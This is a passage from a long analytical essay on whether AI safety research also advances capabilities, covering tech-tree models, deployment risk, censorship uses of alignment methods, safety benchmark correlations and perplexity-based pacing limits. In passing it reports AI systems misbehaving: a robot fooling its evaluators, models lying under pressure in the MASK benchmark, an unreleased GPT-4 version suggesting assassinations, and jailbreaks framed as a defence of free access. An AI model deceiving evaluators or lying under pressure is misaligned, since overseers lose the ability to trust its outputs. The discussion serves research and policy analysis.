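So far, s and c have been fixed numbers for each project. But a finding adds nothing to safety or capabilities until somebody uses it, and people will use the same finding differently. A better way to make models follow instructions could help a safety team run experiments, a company sell a product or a government silence its critics.

### A game of unlocking technologies

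In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Charlie Steiner pictures research as a game played on a "tech tree", a map of technologies that players unlock one after another. Each technology is a node connected to the technologies it builds on. The more strongly a node is connected to what people already have, the faster they can unlock it. A few nodes are superintelligent AI, colored yellow if the AI would be beneficial and red if it would not. As soon as anyone unlocks one of these, the hastiest researchers start building that AI. The aim is for humanity to reach a yellow node before a red one.

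This is hard because the other players have different aims. Pure researchers want to unlock as many nodes as possible. Companies want to be the ones to unlock a profitable node, which Steiner colors green. Reckless players head for the nearest superintelligence, whatever its color. Some players do want a yellow node, but coordinating with them is difficult.

Steiner calls a technology good if getting it for free would improve the chance of winning, given what people have already unlocked and how the other players behave. Suppose a yellow node and a red node are each about ten years away, so the odds are even. A safety team then finds a way to keep AI agents on task during long projects, which brings the yellow node two years closer. Whether this improves the odds depends on what companies do with the method. If they see no product in it, the red node stays ten years away and the odds improve.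 If they see one and put thousands of engineers to work on it, the red node might come four years closer, and the odds get worse.

The best strategy also depends on the player's strength. Steiner advises a strong player to take the shortest path to a yellow node that doesn't pass too close to a red one. A weak player can't choose the field's direction, so it should work out where the dominant approach is heading and do research that will favor yellow nodes there.

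Steiner devised the game largely in reaction to single ratios like Gooen and Shovelain's, and to the two-axis chart Shovelain later drew with Kristoffersson. Steiner objected that these measures summarize a decision about research but don't help anyone reason their way to it. Researchers also tend to measure "alignment" and "capabilities" by a method's immediate effects, which may have little to do with the chance of aligning a superintelligence. The tree prompts more concrete questions, such as whether other people would like to use the method and what they could do with it besides alignment.

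Which projects look dangerous can depend on who receives the result and what they do with it. Steiner worries more about alignment research that helps create an entirely new capability than about alignment research that makes existing products 5% better. One example is AutoGPT, a program that splits a goal into subtasks and gives them to GPT models. It relies on the models to do each subtask faithfully, so better alignment of the models made a new kind of system possible.

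A commenter replied that some causal structure must determine the ratios, and that a tech tree can show part of it. That seems right. Following the tree is a way to estimate c, because it traces what other people will build on a result, but researchers still have to use that estimate in a comparison with the safety gain. Nobody can reliably map technologies that don't exist yet. Steiner grants that uncertainty about the tree pushes researchers back toward rules of thumb, and that some will find other planning methods more useful.

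### Critch's argument

In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that no area of technical AI research, including safety and alignment, is sure to help humanity, because whether an idea makes people safer depends on the human environment in which it is used. An AI that obeys its users will help them build a dangerous AI if they ask, and developers already use coding assistants this way. A truthful AI will give them accurate answers. Tools for understanding a model's internals also speed up its developers' work.

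Critch also thinks that safety advances almost always bring advanced AI sooner, because companies quickly adopt any better way of making a model do what people want, in their products and in the tools their engineers use. But he doesn't conclude that this makes the advances harmful. An earlier arrival might even be safer if waiting would let a lot of computing power build up for a later AI to exploit all at once. Critch advises researchers to form an explicit picture of who will apply their work and how, and says he knows of no shortcut.

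Whether a safety result raises or lowers risk on net depends on who will use it, but a rough idea of who that will be is often enough. Suppose a finding lowers risk by 0.2 points if careful developers adopt it and raises risk by 0.1 points if reckless ones do. It lowers risk on average unless the reckless developers are more than twice as likely to adopt it. A researcher may be able to rule that out without predicting anything else about those developers.

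### A term for deployment

The quantities s and c both measure knowledge, but risk also depends on deployment, meaning where and when people put AI to use. Let d be the extra deployment a project causes, either because people use a system more widely or because they release it earlier. Let w be the rise in risk from each unit of extra deployment. Then

ΔR ≈ b·c + w·d − a·s,

and the project lowers risk when

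a·s > b·c + w·d.

With the new term, even a project that adds nothing to capabilities can raise risk on net. Suppose a new safety test lowers risk by 0.1 points but leads four industries to hand important systems over to AI, and each handover adds 0.03 points. Risk then rises by 0.02 points.

The value of w can also be negative, because people learn from the systems they use. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) write that Microsoft could have used human feedback training to make Sydney, its hostile Bing chatbot, less blatantly misaligned, but that the world may be better off because it didn't. The training might not have worked on more capable systems, so a polite Sydney might have made people too confident about later ones. The hostile version made more people aware of alignment problems and did little harm. Critch was similarly glad that OpenAI released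 GPT-4 to the public quickly, because it helped people begin to understand and deal with AI. Both systems were too weak to cause a catastrophe, and w is much more likely to be positive for stronger ones.

### When safety work gets a dangerous system released

Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for a company to release but not safe enough for society to want it released. The valley exists because a developer can keep much of the profit from a release while other people bear most of the harm from a disaster.

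Suppose a release would earn the developer $10 billion and be worth $50 billion to society as a whole, while a catastrophe would cost the developer $100 billion and society $10 trillion. On average, the developer gains from a release if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 0.5%.

| Chance of catastrophe if released | Does the developer release it? | Risk people face | Does society gain from release? |
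|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 0% | No |
| 5% | Yes | 5% | No |
| 0.4% | Yes | 0.4% | Yes |

If a developer would release the system at a 5% risk but not at 20%, safety research that lowers the risk from 20% to 5% makes the system safer but raises the risk people face from zero to 5%. Further research that lowers it from 5% to 0.4% does a great deal of good. A line of research can therefore do harm if it stops halfway, even when continuing it would help. If a rival was going to release a similar system at 20% anyway, releasing the safer one first may reduce risk.

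A regulator can remove the valley. If the developer needed a license, and the regulator granted one only when the chance was below 0.5%, lowering the chance from 20% to 5% would not lead to a release. Guest and colleagues recommend licensing for this reason, along with strong security to stop reckless groups from stealing a model. These measures reduce w·d without changing the research, so a project that would otherwise increase risk on net can reduce it in a country with good regulation.

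In this example the developer at least knows the true chance of catastrophe, but safety research can also create a false sense of security. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. A training method that produces convincing appearances of this kind adds to d and hardly at all to s. A method that works on today's systems can also mislead if it persuades governments that they don't need rules for future systems. Guest and colleagues want outside auditors to assess risky systems, and developers to keep the ability to withdraw a system after release.

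Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside accept part of this argument. They agree that even pure safety work could bring dangerous AI sooner, because companies are more likely to deploy systems that people regard as safe. But they argue that this effect is very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They also object that anyone this concerned about side effects would have to stop discussing AI risk altogether, since discussion draws attention and perhaps investment to AI.

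The comparison shows that a safety researcher does much less harm than a capability researcher. But a safety project reduces risk on net only if w·d is smaller than the project's own a·s. For most papers it probably is, because companies rarely base a release decision on one paper. The danger of a net increase in risk is greater for work that removes the last obstacle to a particular release, such as a filter that persuades a company's executives that its model won't help anyone make a weapon.

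### Misuse of alignment methods

Guest and colleagues list four ways in which alignment work can backfire, roughly in order of how much harm they expect from each. The first is the "relative progress problem", in which alignment work advances capabilities more than safeguards. One cause is that warnings about powerful AI can make people want to build it. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI all began partly out of concern about AI risk. This harm comes through faster progress in capabilities, but two of the others, the false sense of security and the dangerous valley, can do harm even if advanced AI arrives on the same date.

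The "bad principal problem" arises when the principal, meaning whoever an AI system serves, has harmful aims. If a totalitarian government wants to use AI for mass surveillance, better alignment gives it a more useful system that is less likely to backfire. In the formula, w is much larger for a police state than for a hospital, even if both use the same method.

It also matters within one company whose wishes a method serves. OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-4 to be helpful before training it to be harmless. A tester of the version in between posed as someone who wanted to slow AI progress, and the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named targets. In a sense, that version was better aligned with its users than the one OpenAI released.

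Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that governments and companies already use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. They go through each stage of building a model:

- **Training data.** Chinese companies filter out material that the state considers a problem. Some Western models also censor themselves when people write to them in simplified Chinese, because censorship has shaped the Chinese text they learned from.
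- **Later training.** China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.
- **Controls during use.** Journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. In the United States, changes to the hidden instructions of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok apparently moved its answers toward Musk's political views.

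Censors can use the same techniques that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb, so improving those techniques can make censorship easier. For example, when a model learns from written guidelines, as in Anthropic's "constitutional" method, a developer can change its values by writing a new document instead of collecting thousands of new human ratings. Defenses against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, stop a terrorist who wants a recipe for a weapon, but they also stop a citizen who wants to read about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Ball and Hackemann report the view that jailbreaks therefore safeguard freedom, much like the VPNs people use to get around internet censorship.

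Their evidence shows that censors use these methods, but not how much weaker censorship would be without alignment research. Governments have other tools, and Ball and Hackemann mention that China keeps Western models out. Most of this harm also falls outside R, because a chatbot's refusal to discuss history is not a catastrophe as defined here. The harm would count toward R if AI helped a regime make its power permanent.

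Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue. They cite reports of suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots, and expect alignment to matter even more as AI acts with less supervision. They also call for tests that reveal what a model suppresses, more disclosure by companies, and enough competing models that no single company or country controls what people can find out.

### Publishing, sharing and keeping quiet

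Researchers can't choose what others do with a result, but they have some control over who gets it. In Gooen and Shovelain's model, leaked capability research matters only if it reaches the group that eventually builds AGI. Safety organizations can therefore share risky findings with one another as long as no one else gets them. Even published work may do little harm if the people building AGI don't read the safety literature.

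A hypothetical finding provides 4 units of safety and 2 of capability if everyone has it. As in an earlier example, each unit of safety lowers risk by 0.1 points and each unit of capability raises it by 0.3. All these figures, and the others below, are invented.

| Who gets the finding | Safety gained | Capability that reaches likely builders | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4 | 2 | +0.2 points |
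| A few outside safety teams | 2 | 0.4 | −0.08 points |
| Only the team that found it | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.02 points |
| Only the leading AI companies | 3 | 2 | +0.3 points |

Restricting who receives a finding improves its ratio of safety to capability contribution if it cuts the capability contribution by a larger fraction than the safety contribution. That is possible when the people who need the safety result are not the ones building the dangerous system. A test that outside evaluators can run on finished models may meet this condition, but a safer way to train the most powerful models does not, because only the companies that train those models can use it.

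Guest and colleagues suggest that funders consider sharing some findings that advance both safety and capabilities only with people working on safeguards, and they name Britain's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as possible channels. But they expect this to be the wrong choice in many cases, because secrecy goes against scientific norms of openness and makes it harder for others to check a finding or build on it.

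Steiner is more skeptical of secrecy. Publishing brings money and prestige, which support more research, while secrecy mainly helps a strong player who wants to keep rivals from racing to a red node. Steiner thinks secrets lose their value quickly, and that people who expect a result to be dangerous in other hands should usually not do the research. A researcher who learns something surprising may still have good reason not to publish it. Secrecy may also become more attractive to companies as they get close to superintelligence. In the discussion of Gooen and Shovelain's paper, an author who favored publishing little AGI research was also pessimistic about keeping the biggest secrets, guessing that a group that knew how to build AGI could hide that knowledge for 20 years at most. The author suggested starting with safety projects that need no secrecy.

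In public, the leading laboratories have mostly talked about sharing safety results. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published joint safety research, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models* describes as an effort to find blind spots in each company's own tests. That November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called on frontier laboratories to share safety research and what they learn about new risks. It gave no rule for sharing a safety finding that would also help a rival train a stronger model.

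By September 2026, OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a competition law exemption for this work. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch a joint standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027.

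These companies are among the most likely to build dangerously powerful AI, so if they share a mixed finding with one another, its capability contribution counts in full, as in the last row of the table. The harm then depends on whether they use the finding to go faster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up, and Digi.no reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed him. If the companies kept to an agreed pace, a finding that made capability research easier would not make such AI arrive sooner, so b would fall and more mixed projects would pass. If the agreement later broke down, they would still have the finding and could use it to speed up.

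## Why many projects cannot be sorted into safety or capabilities

If AI companies agree to slow capability research until safety research catches up, someone has to classify each project as one or the other. Anyone estimating how much a single project contributes to capabilities has the same problem, and even people who have worked on AI safety for years disagree about what "capability" covers.

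### Two meanings of "capability"

Dan Hendrycks uses "capabilities" to mean abilities that help with almost any task. He leaves out skills for a single application, such as modeling the climate. Hendrycks and Mazeika's long list of capabilities includes prediction, classification, efficiency, data compression, carrying out clear instructions, helpfulness, reasoning, planning, doing research, pursuing open-ended goals and self-improvement.

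In an online exchange with Hendrycks, Paul Christiano complained that safety researchers seemed to use "capabilities" to mean "anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term". Christiano thought this meaning was too vague to support a rule against side effects on capabilities.

Whether robustness research counts as capabilities work depends on what "capabilities" means. Hendrycks said that most work on adversarial robustness, or withstanding inputs designed to fool a model, does not advance capabilities as a side effect and, if anything, tends to lower a model's accuracy on ordinary images. Christiano replied that unreliability keeps companies from using AI in many places, so any robustness research that works outside the laboratory makes AI products more valuable. They disagreed about honesty in the same way. Christiano pointed out that confident false statements were a major obstacle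 to products at companies like Google. Hendrycks answered that making something more valuable is different from making it more capable in general.

Both can be right because they describe different effects. Suppose a new method stops stickers on road signs from fooling a driverless car. The method doesn't make the car's software better at reasoning or planning, so it is safety work by Hendrycks's definition. But the manufacturer can now sell more cars. In the terms used earlier, those sales add to deployment, d, and they add to capabilities only if some of the revenue pays for research on more powerful AI.

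Neither meaning quite matches the capability contribution c, which is knowledge that helps people build dangerously powerful AI. Classification is on Hendrycks's list, but classifying dog breeds more accurately probably does little to bring such AI closer. A cheaper way to cool data centers could make such AI arrive sooner without changing what any model can do.

A topic's classification can also change over time. Hendrycks said that if robustness research became the best way to raise ordinary accuracy, many capability researchers would take it up, and safety researchers should then work on something else.

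### Splitting truthfulness into parts

Some mixed goals can be separated into a safety part and a capability part. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A model is accurate if its beliefs are true, calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, and honest if it tells people what it believes. Accuracy is a capability, and a model made as accurate as possible would be a general research assistant, which people could use to build stronger AI. Hendrycks counts calibration and honesty as safety goals.

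The difference matters when a model's output contradicts what it has learned. For example, a model might have learned that a drug failed its trial and still write a press release saying the drug worked, and teaching it more medicine wouldn't fix that.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's honesty separately from its accuracy. Each of its 1,500 cases concerns a fact that people can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask the model about the fact several times in a neutral way to find out what it believes. They also give it a task that pressures it to say something false. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief is false.

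Of the ten models whose lying rates the paper lists, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 27% of cases, and Grok 2 most often, in 63%. Ren and colleagues also ranked 27 models by accuracy, honesty and the computing power used to train them. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 87%) but less honest (−60%). A rank correlation of 100% means that two rankings are the same, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

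Part of the negative correlation may arise because, under this test, a model cannot lie about a fact if it has no consistent belief about it. A small model that doesn't know 40% of the answers can therefore lie in at most 60% of cases. Even so, the results don't suggest that larger models become honest on their own.

Separating calibration from accuracy depends on the formula. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and what turns out to be true. Take the answers a model gives with confidence m, and let t be the share of them that are right. For answers that are simply right or wrong, their average score is

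(t − m)² + t(1 − t),

and lower is better. The first term is the calibration error. The second depends only on how often the model is right.

A model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. The calibration term of the Brier score is zero for both. But their full Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, so the second model looks much better calibrated only because it is more accurate. *Safetywashing* found a 95.5% correlation between chat models' Brier scores and their accuracy, but a 20.1% correlation when it used a measure based only on the calibration term. The Brier score can still be a fair way to compare two calibration methods on one model, since the model's accuracy stays about the same.

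### Alignment is partly a capability

A goal is harder to split into safety and capabilities when the safety part is useful for nearly everything. A system that doesn't do what people ask is of little use to them, however clever it is. Hendrycks's list of general capabilities includes carrying out clear instructions and being helpful, and Ouyang and colleagues used human feedback to teach GPT-3 to do both.

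Hendrycks and Mazeika object to calling it safety work to train models on people's preferences. They argue that people prefer smarter models, so a model that learns people's preferences about summaries and computer code becomes more intelligent in general. They would rather researchers teach models lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge.

Standard alignment tests don't capture the difference between what a system is able to do and how easily people can direct it. The distinction itself makes sense, and a defender of alignment research can appeal to it. *Safetywashing* examined two of these tests. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions. In Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. MT-Bench had a 79% correlation with general capability and Chatbot Arena had a 62% correlation, which is about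 as strong as the average correlation of 67.5% between two capability tests.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which scores models on their tendency toward dangerous behavior in areas such as cybersecurity, used Chatbot Arena ratings to measure general capability. It found a correlation of only about 10% between those ratings and safety. The ratings come from people's votes, which another study treated as a measure of alignment. Neither use is a mistake, since people vote for answers that are both competent and what they asked for.

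Tests of moral knowledge and moral behavior also relate differently to capability. In *Safetywashing*, scores on a test of whether models recognize everyday moral considerations had a correlation of 82% with capability. The correlation was −50% for a set of adventure games that measure how ruthlessly a model behaves, and −67% for a test of whether models avoid flattering users by repeating their opinions. More capable models tended to know more about ethics but also to flatter users more. The paper warns against assuming that every test of behavior will correlate negatively with capability.

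According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), researchers have usually counted a response as safe if the model refuses a harmful request, but recent work also gives credit for helpfulness, such as explaining why the model can't comply. A good explanation takes more ability than a flat refusal, so as tests start to reward explanations, capable models may get higher safety scores without becoming any less likely to comply with harmful requests.

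Christiano thinks AI safety depends on how safe systems are once they are strong enough to take over, because weaker systems were never going to do so. In his view, people compare the wrong things when they conclude that capability progress makes AI safer because a smarter system better understands what people don't want. He agrees that smarter AI would crash fewer cars and be less likely to start a war by misreading a situation. But he considers most risks of this kind non-catastrophic, and improvements that address only those risks add little to s.

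### Testing a method for side effects

To settle such questions, Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure a method's effect on general benchmarks as well as on a safety score. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside used anomaly detection to show why this is useful. If detection kept improving with accuracy at the usual rate, an image model with perfect accuracy would still score only about 88% on detection, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Better models alone wouldn't solve the problem, so researchers need methods that improve detection at every level of accuracy.

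For work that one benchmark can't capture, Hendrycks and Mazeika offer the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire of 15 items that researchers can attach to a paper. The first eight concern the long-term benefit. For instance, researchers describe a future disaster that the work could prevent, and tick a box if the results depend on strong theoretical assumptions. The next six cover side effects on capabilities:

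- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
- In what way could it speed up capabilities or bring catastrophic risks sooner?
- Does it advance tasks that capability researchers already work on?
- Does it help with anything on the list of general capabilities?
- Among people, does general intelligence or education strongly predict the skill in question?
- Does it improve safety along with, or because of, other capabilities?

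The last item leaves room for other comments. The appendix to *The Expertise Problem* answers the first two of these six questions.

The sheet makes researchers argue against their own project, which they rarely do in papers otherwise. But a tick doesn't show how large an effect is, and the researchers fill in the sheet themselves. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer is decisive.

The answers to these questions can also conflict. One of the first eight questions is whether the method greatly reduces capability or economic value, since companies under pressure won't use a method that does. Suppose a safety filter makes a model 20% slower, and a new version makes it only 5% slower. Efficiency is on the list of general capabilities, so the new filter counts as a capabilities gain over the old one. But the filtered model is still slower than one with no filter, so the improvement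 doesn't make the fastest available model any faster. Its classification therefore depends on which model one uses as the baseline.

General benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. If a safety method made one of today's best models far better at research, the model's MMLU score might hardly change, and the method would seem to have no side effect on capabilities. Detecting the improvement requires a benchmark hard enough that the best models can still score higher.

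### Comparing many models

*Safetywashing* examines safety benchmarks rather than individual methods. The researchers took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score. They then compared how the models ranked by capabilities score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark, and treated correlations below 40% as low. For image models, they used ordinary accuracy as the capabilities score.

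About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to measure largely general capability. Tests with the same stated goal often gave opposite results.

| Goal | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Questions about common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Supervising AI smarter than people | Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 77.7% |
| Robust language models | Questions chosen because they fooled older models | 81.5% |
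| Robust language models | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Robust image models | Naturally confusing photos | 97.9% |
| Robust image models | Photos with small changes computed to fool the model | −41.8% |
| Lack of bias | Questions whose text contains the answer | 76.8% |
| Lack of bias | Questions whose text leaves the answer open | −37.3% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | Multiple-choice questions on biosecurity | −87.5% |

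Some developers use the wrong tests. According to *Safetywashing*, Google DeepMind has reported results on the bias benchmark's questions with clear answers as a safety measure, but the benchmark includes those questions only as a comparison for the ones without clear answers.

The paper advises safety researchers to leave properties that improve with general capability to the rest of the field, and to work on problems that will remain. A high correlation with capability is evidence that p is high, meaning that others would have produced the safety gain anyway, but it doesn't show that the gain will be large enough or come in time. In anomaly detection, for example, the trend is upward but reaches only 88%.

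The correlations may also be higher than they would be among the leading models alone, because the 26 models range from half a billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The smallest do badly on almost any test that requires knowledge. A company choosing between two of its best models is comparing much more similar systems.

Later research suggests caution about individual correlations. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. If the score gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, its correlation with MMLU is 71%. If the score is the share of safe records correctly judged safe, the correlation is only 16%, down from 85% with the first nine models.

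Wang and colleagues also thought at first they had found a tradeoff between two benchmarks, with a correlation of −64% across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When they repeatedly picked seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the samples gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

A model can get a high safety score because it is weak. On AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, the safety score is one minus the share of the task that the agent completes, so it doesn't distinguish a model that refuses from one that tries and fails. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score of the 18 models and one of the lowest scores on science questions.

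Those science questions were GPQA, a benchmark that its creators hoped would help researchers learn to supervise AI smarter than people. Wang and colleagues use GPQA as one of their two measures of capability.

### What the correlations leave out

Even a reliable correlation between a benchmark and capability across finished models doesn't show what one paper contributed. For example, three models with capability scores of 1, 2 and 3 might get 50%, 60% and 70% on a truthfulness test. If a new method adds 5 points to each model's truthfulness and changes nothing else, the results become 55%, 65% and 75% and still correlate perfectly with capability. Yet by Hendrycks's test, the method is pure safety work.

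Jailbreak benchmarks have low correlations with capability, but a new jailbreak defense could depend on a better way of training models, which might also improve their mathematics. Correlations measured before the defense existed wouldn't show that improvement. To find out what a paper contributed, researchers have to apply its method to some models and compare them with otherwise identical models that lack it.

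That experiment would still miss most effects on when more powerful systems arrive. The paper might give a rival company an idea, or persuade an investor to pay for a larger model. A method might also raise scores on every current benchmark but never help anyone build more powerful systems. Nobody can put a correlation into the condition s/c > b/a, or use it with Christiano's exchange rate, because it isn't an amount of research or a number of days.

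### No agreed scale for capability

Measuring how much a project advances capabilities requires a scale, and in late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about a proposed one. On November 22, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none would cross until people could understand and monitor AI well enough.

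Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then over N tokens

loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, the same as a model guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower values of both are better. Developers measure them after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

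Perplexity has advantages as a scale. Faulty exam questions don't put a ceiling on it, and Pachocki argues that nearly everything modern AI can do draws on what models learn by predicting text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called it an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures on December 4, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

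First, pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems, write code and behave well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. The other scores below come from a Chinese news report, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026), and the losses come from a Chinese technology column, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026).

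| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss.

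Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the limit by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing it, so a single Z in the test passage makes its perplexity infinite, however capable the model is otherwise. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would catch anything so crude, but expect subtler cases in which it is unclear what counts as cheating.

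The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also wants developers to track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

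Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, explains that scores differ partly because companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Larsen and colleagues think an outside group could fix much of this with a shared set of test passages. They support the limit despite its flaws because they think slowing AI down is urgent and expect that people could improve the standard later.

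The first objection matters most for judging mixed projects. Human feedback training, the standard example of a mixed project, happens after pretraining, so it can't change a model's pretraining loss. It therefore contributes nothing to capabilities as measured by perplexity, though it may contribute a lot as measured by a score for the finished model. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same perplexity, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If perplexity were the measure, most of what OpenAI's researchers achieved in those years would not count as capability progress.

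Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses 19 downloadable models to estimate how much progress doesn't show up in perplexity. Among models with the same perplexity, newer ones gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best downloadable models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (plausibly 35 to 75%) didn't show up in perplexity. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' private models.

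An index like this can at least convert a capability gain into time. The top score on it rises by 16.6 points a year, so one point equals about 22 days of progress. But the conversion depends on the index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress on its index became 90% faster in April 2024, whereas progress in the length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, became 40% faster that October. Two people who use different scales can therefore disagree about how many days of progress a method's gain equals, even if they agree on every test result.

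Part of the trend also comes from more computing power. Epoch AI estimates how much comes from better software by combining its index with data on the computing power used for each model. A research project normally contributes only to the software part.

### Which labels hold up

A project can reliably be labeled "safety" or "capabilities" if the label stays the same under every reasonable definition and scale. The table shows how four kinds of research are labeled under three of these definitions and scales.

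| Research | Adds general ability? | Makes products more valuable? | Lowers pretraining loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more efficient way to pretrain models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training with human feedback | Yes | Yes | No |
| A defense against jailbreaks | Usually not | Yes | No |
| A test that catches models lying | No | Slightly | No |

More efficient pretraining is capability research under any definition, even if a safety team develops it and it improves scores on a truthfulness test. A test for lying is almost as clearly safety research, because it doesn't make a model more capable and larger models don't do better on it by default. Its status as safety research would be doubtful only if companies used it mainly to sell models sooner.

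Jailbreak defenses probably add little to a model's general ability, so c is small, but they can still increase deployment, so d is uncertain. With human feedback training, even c depends on the scale, so whether someone calls it "safety" or "capabilities" mostly depends on which scale they have in mind. A researcher deciding whether to do such work should estimate each effect separately instead of relying on the label.

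Field names are the least reliable labels for sorting projects into safety or capabilities. "Robustness" covers work on photos that are naturally confusing, where progress tracks a model's accuracy almost perfectly, and work on photos that have been deliberately altered, where it doesn't. A funder who wants to support safety research has to ask which kind a proposal is about.

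## Three kinds of research put to the test

Whether a mixed project lowers risk depends largely on what it added to safety, what it added to capabilities, whether others would have produced the same results, and who used them. The evidence is most complete for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because one of its findings helped inspire a new design for language models and later papers show what became of that design.

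### From induction heads to H3

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, studied why language models predict a text better the more of it they have read. Much of the improvement comes from induction heads, parts of a model that look for an earlier appearance of the current token and copy what came after it. If a story has already mentioned Harry Potter, an induction head helps the model continue the next "Harry" with "Potter". The paper also gave a safety reason for the study, since learning from context makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long text.

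Most language models are transformers, which use attention to compare each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models instead update a running summary of fixed size as they process a text, and their computation grows almost in proportion to its length. In 2022 they were still clearly worse than transformers at language.

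In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used the research on induction heads to find out why. They gave small models two memory tasks. The first was to recall the token that followed a special marker, and the second was to recall the value paired with a key. In the second task, the right answer after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" is 2.

| Model | Token after a marker | Value paired with a key |
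|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

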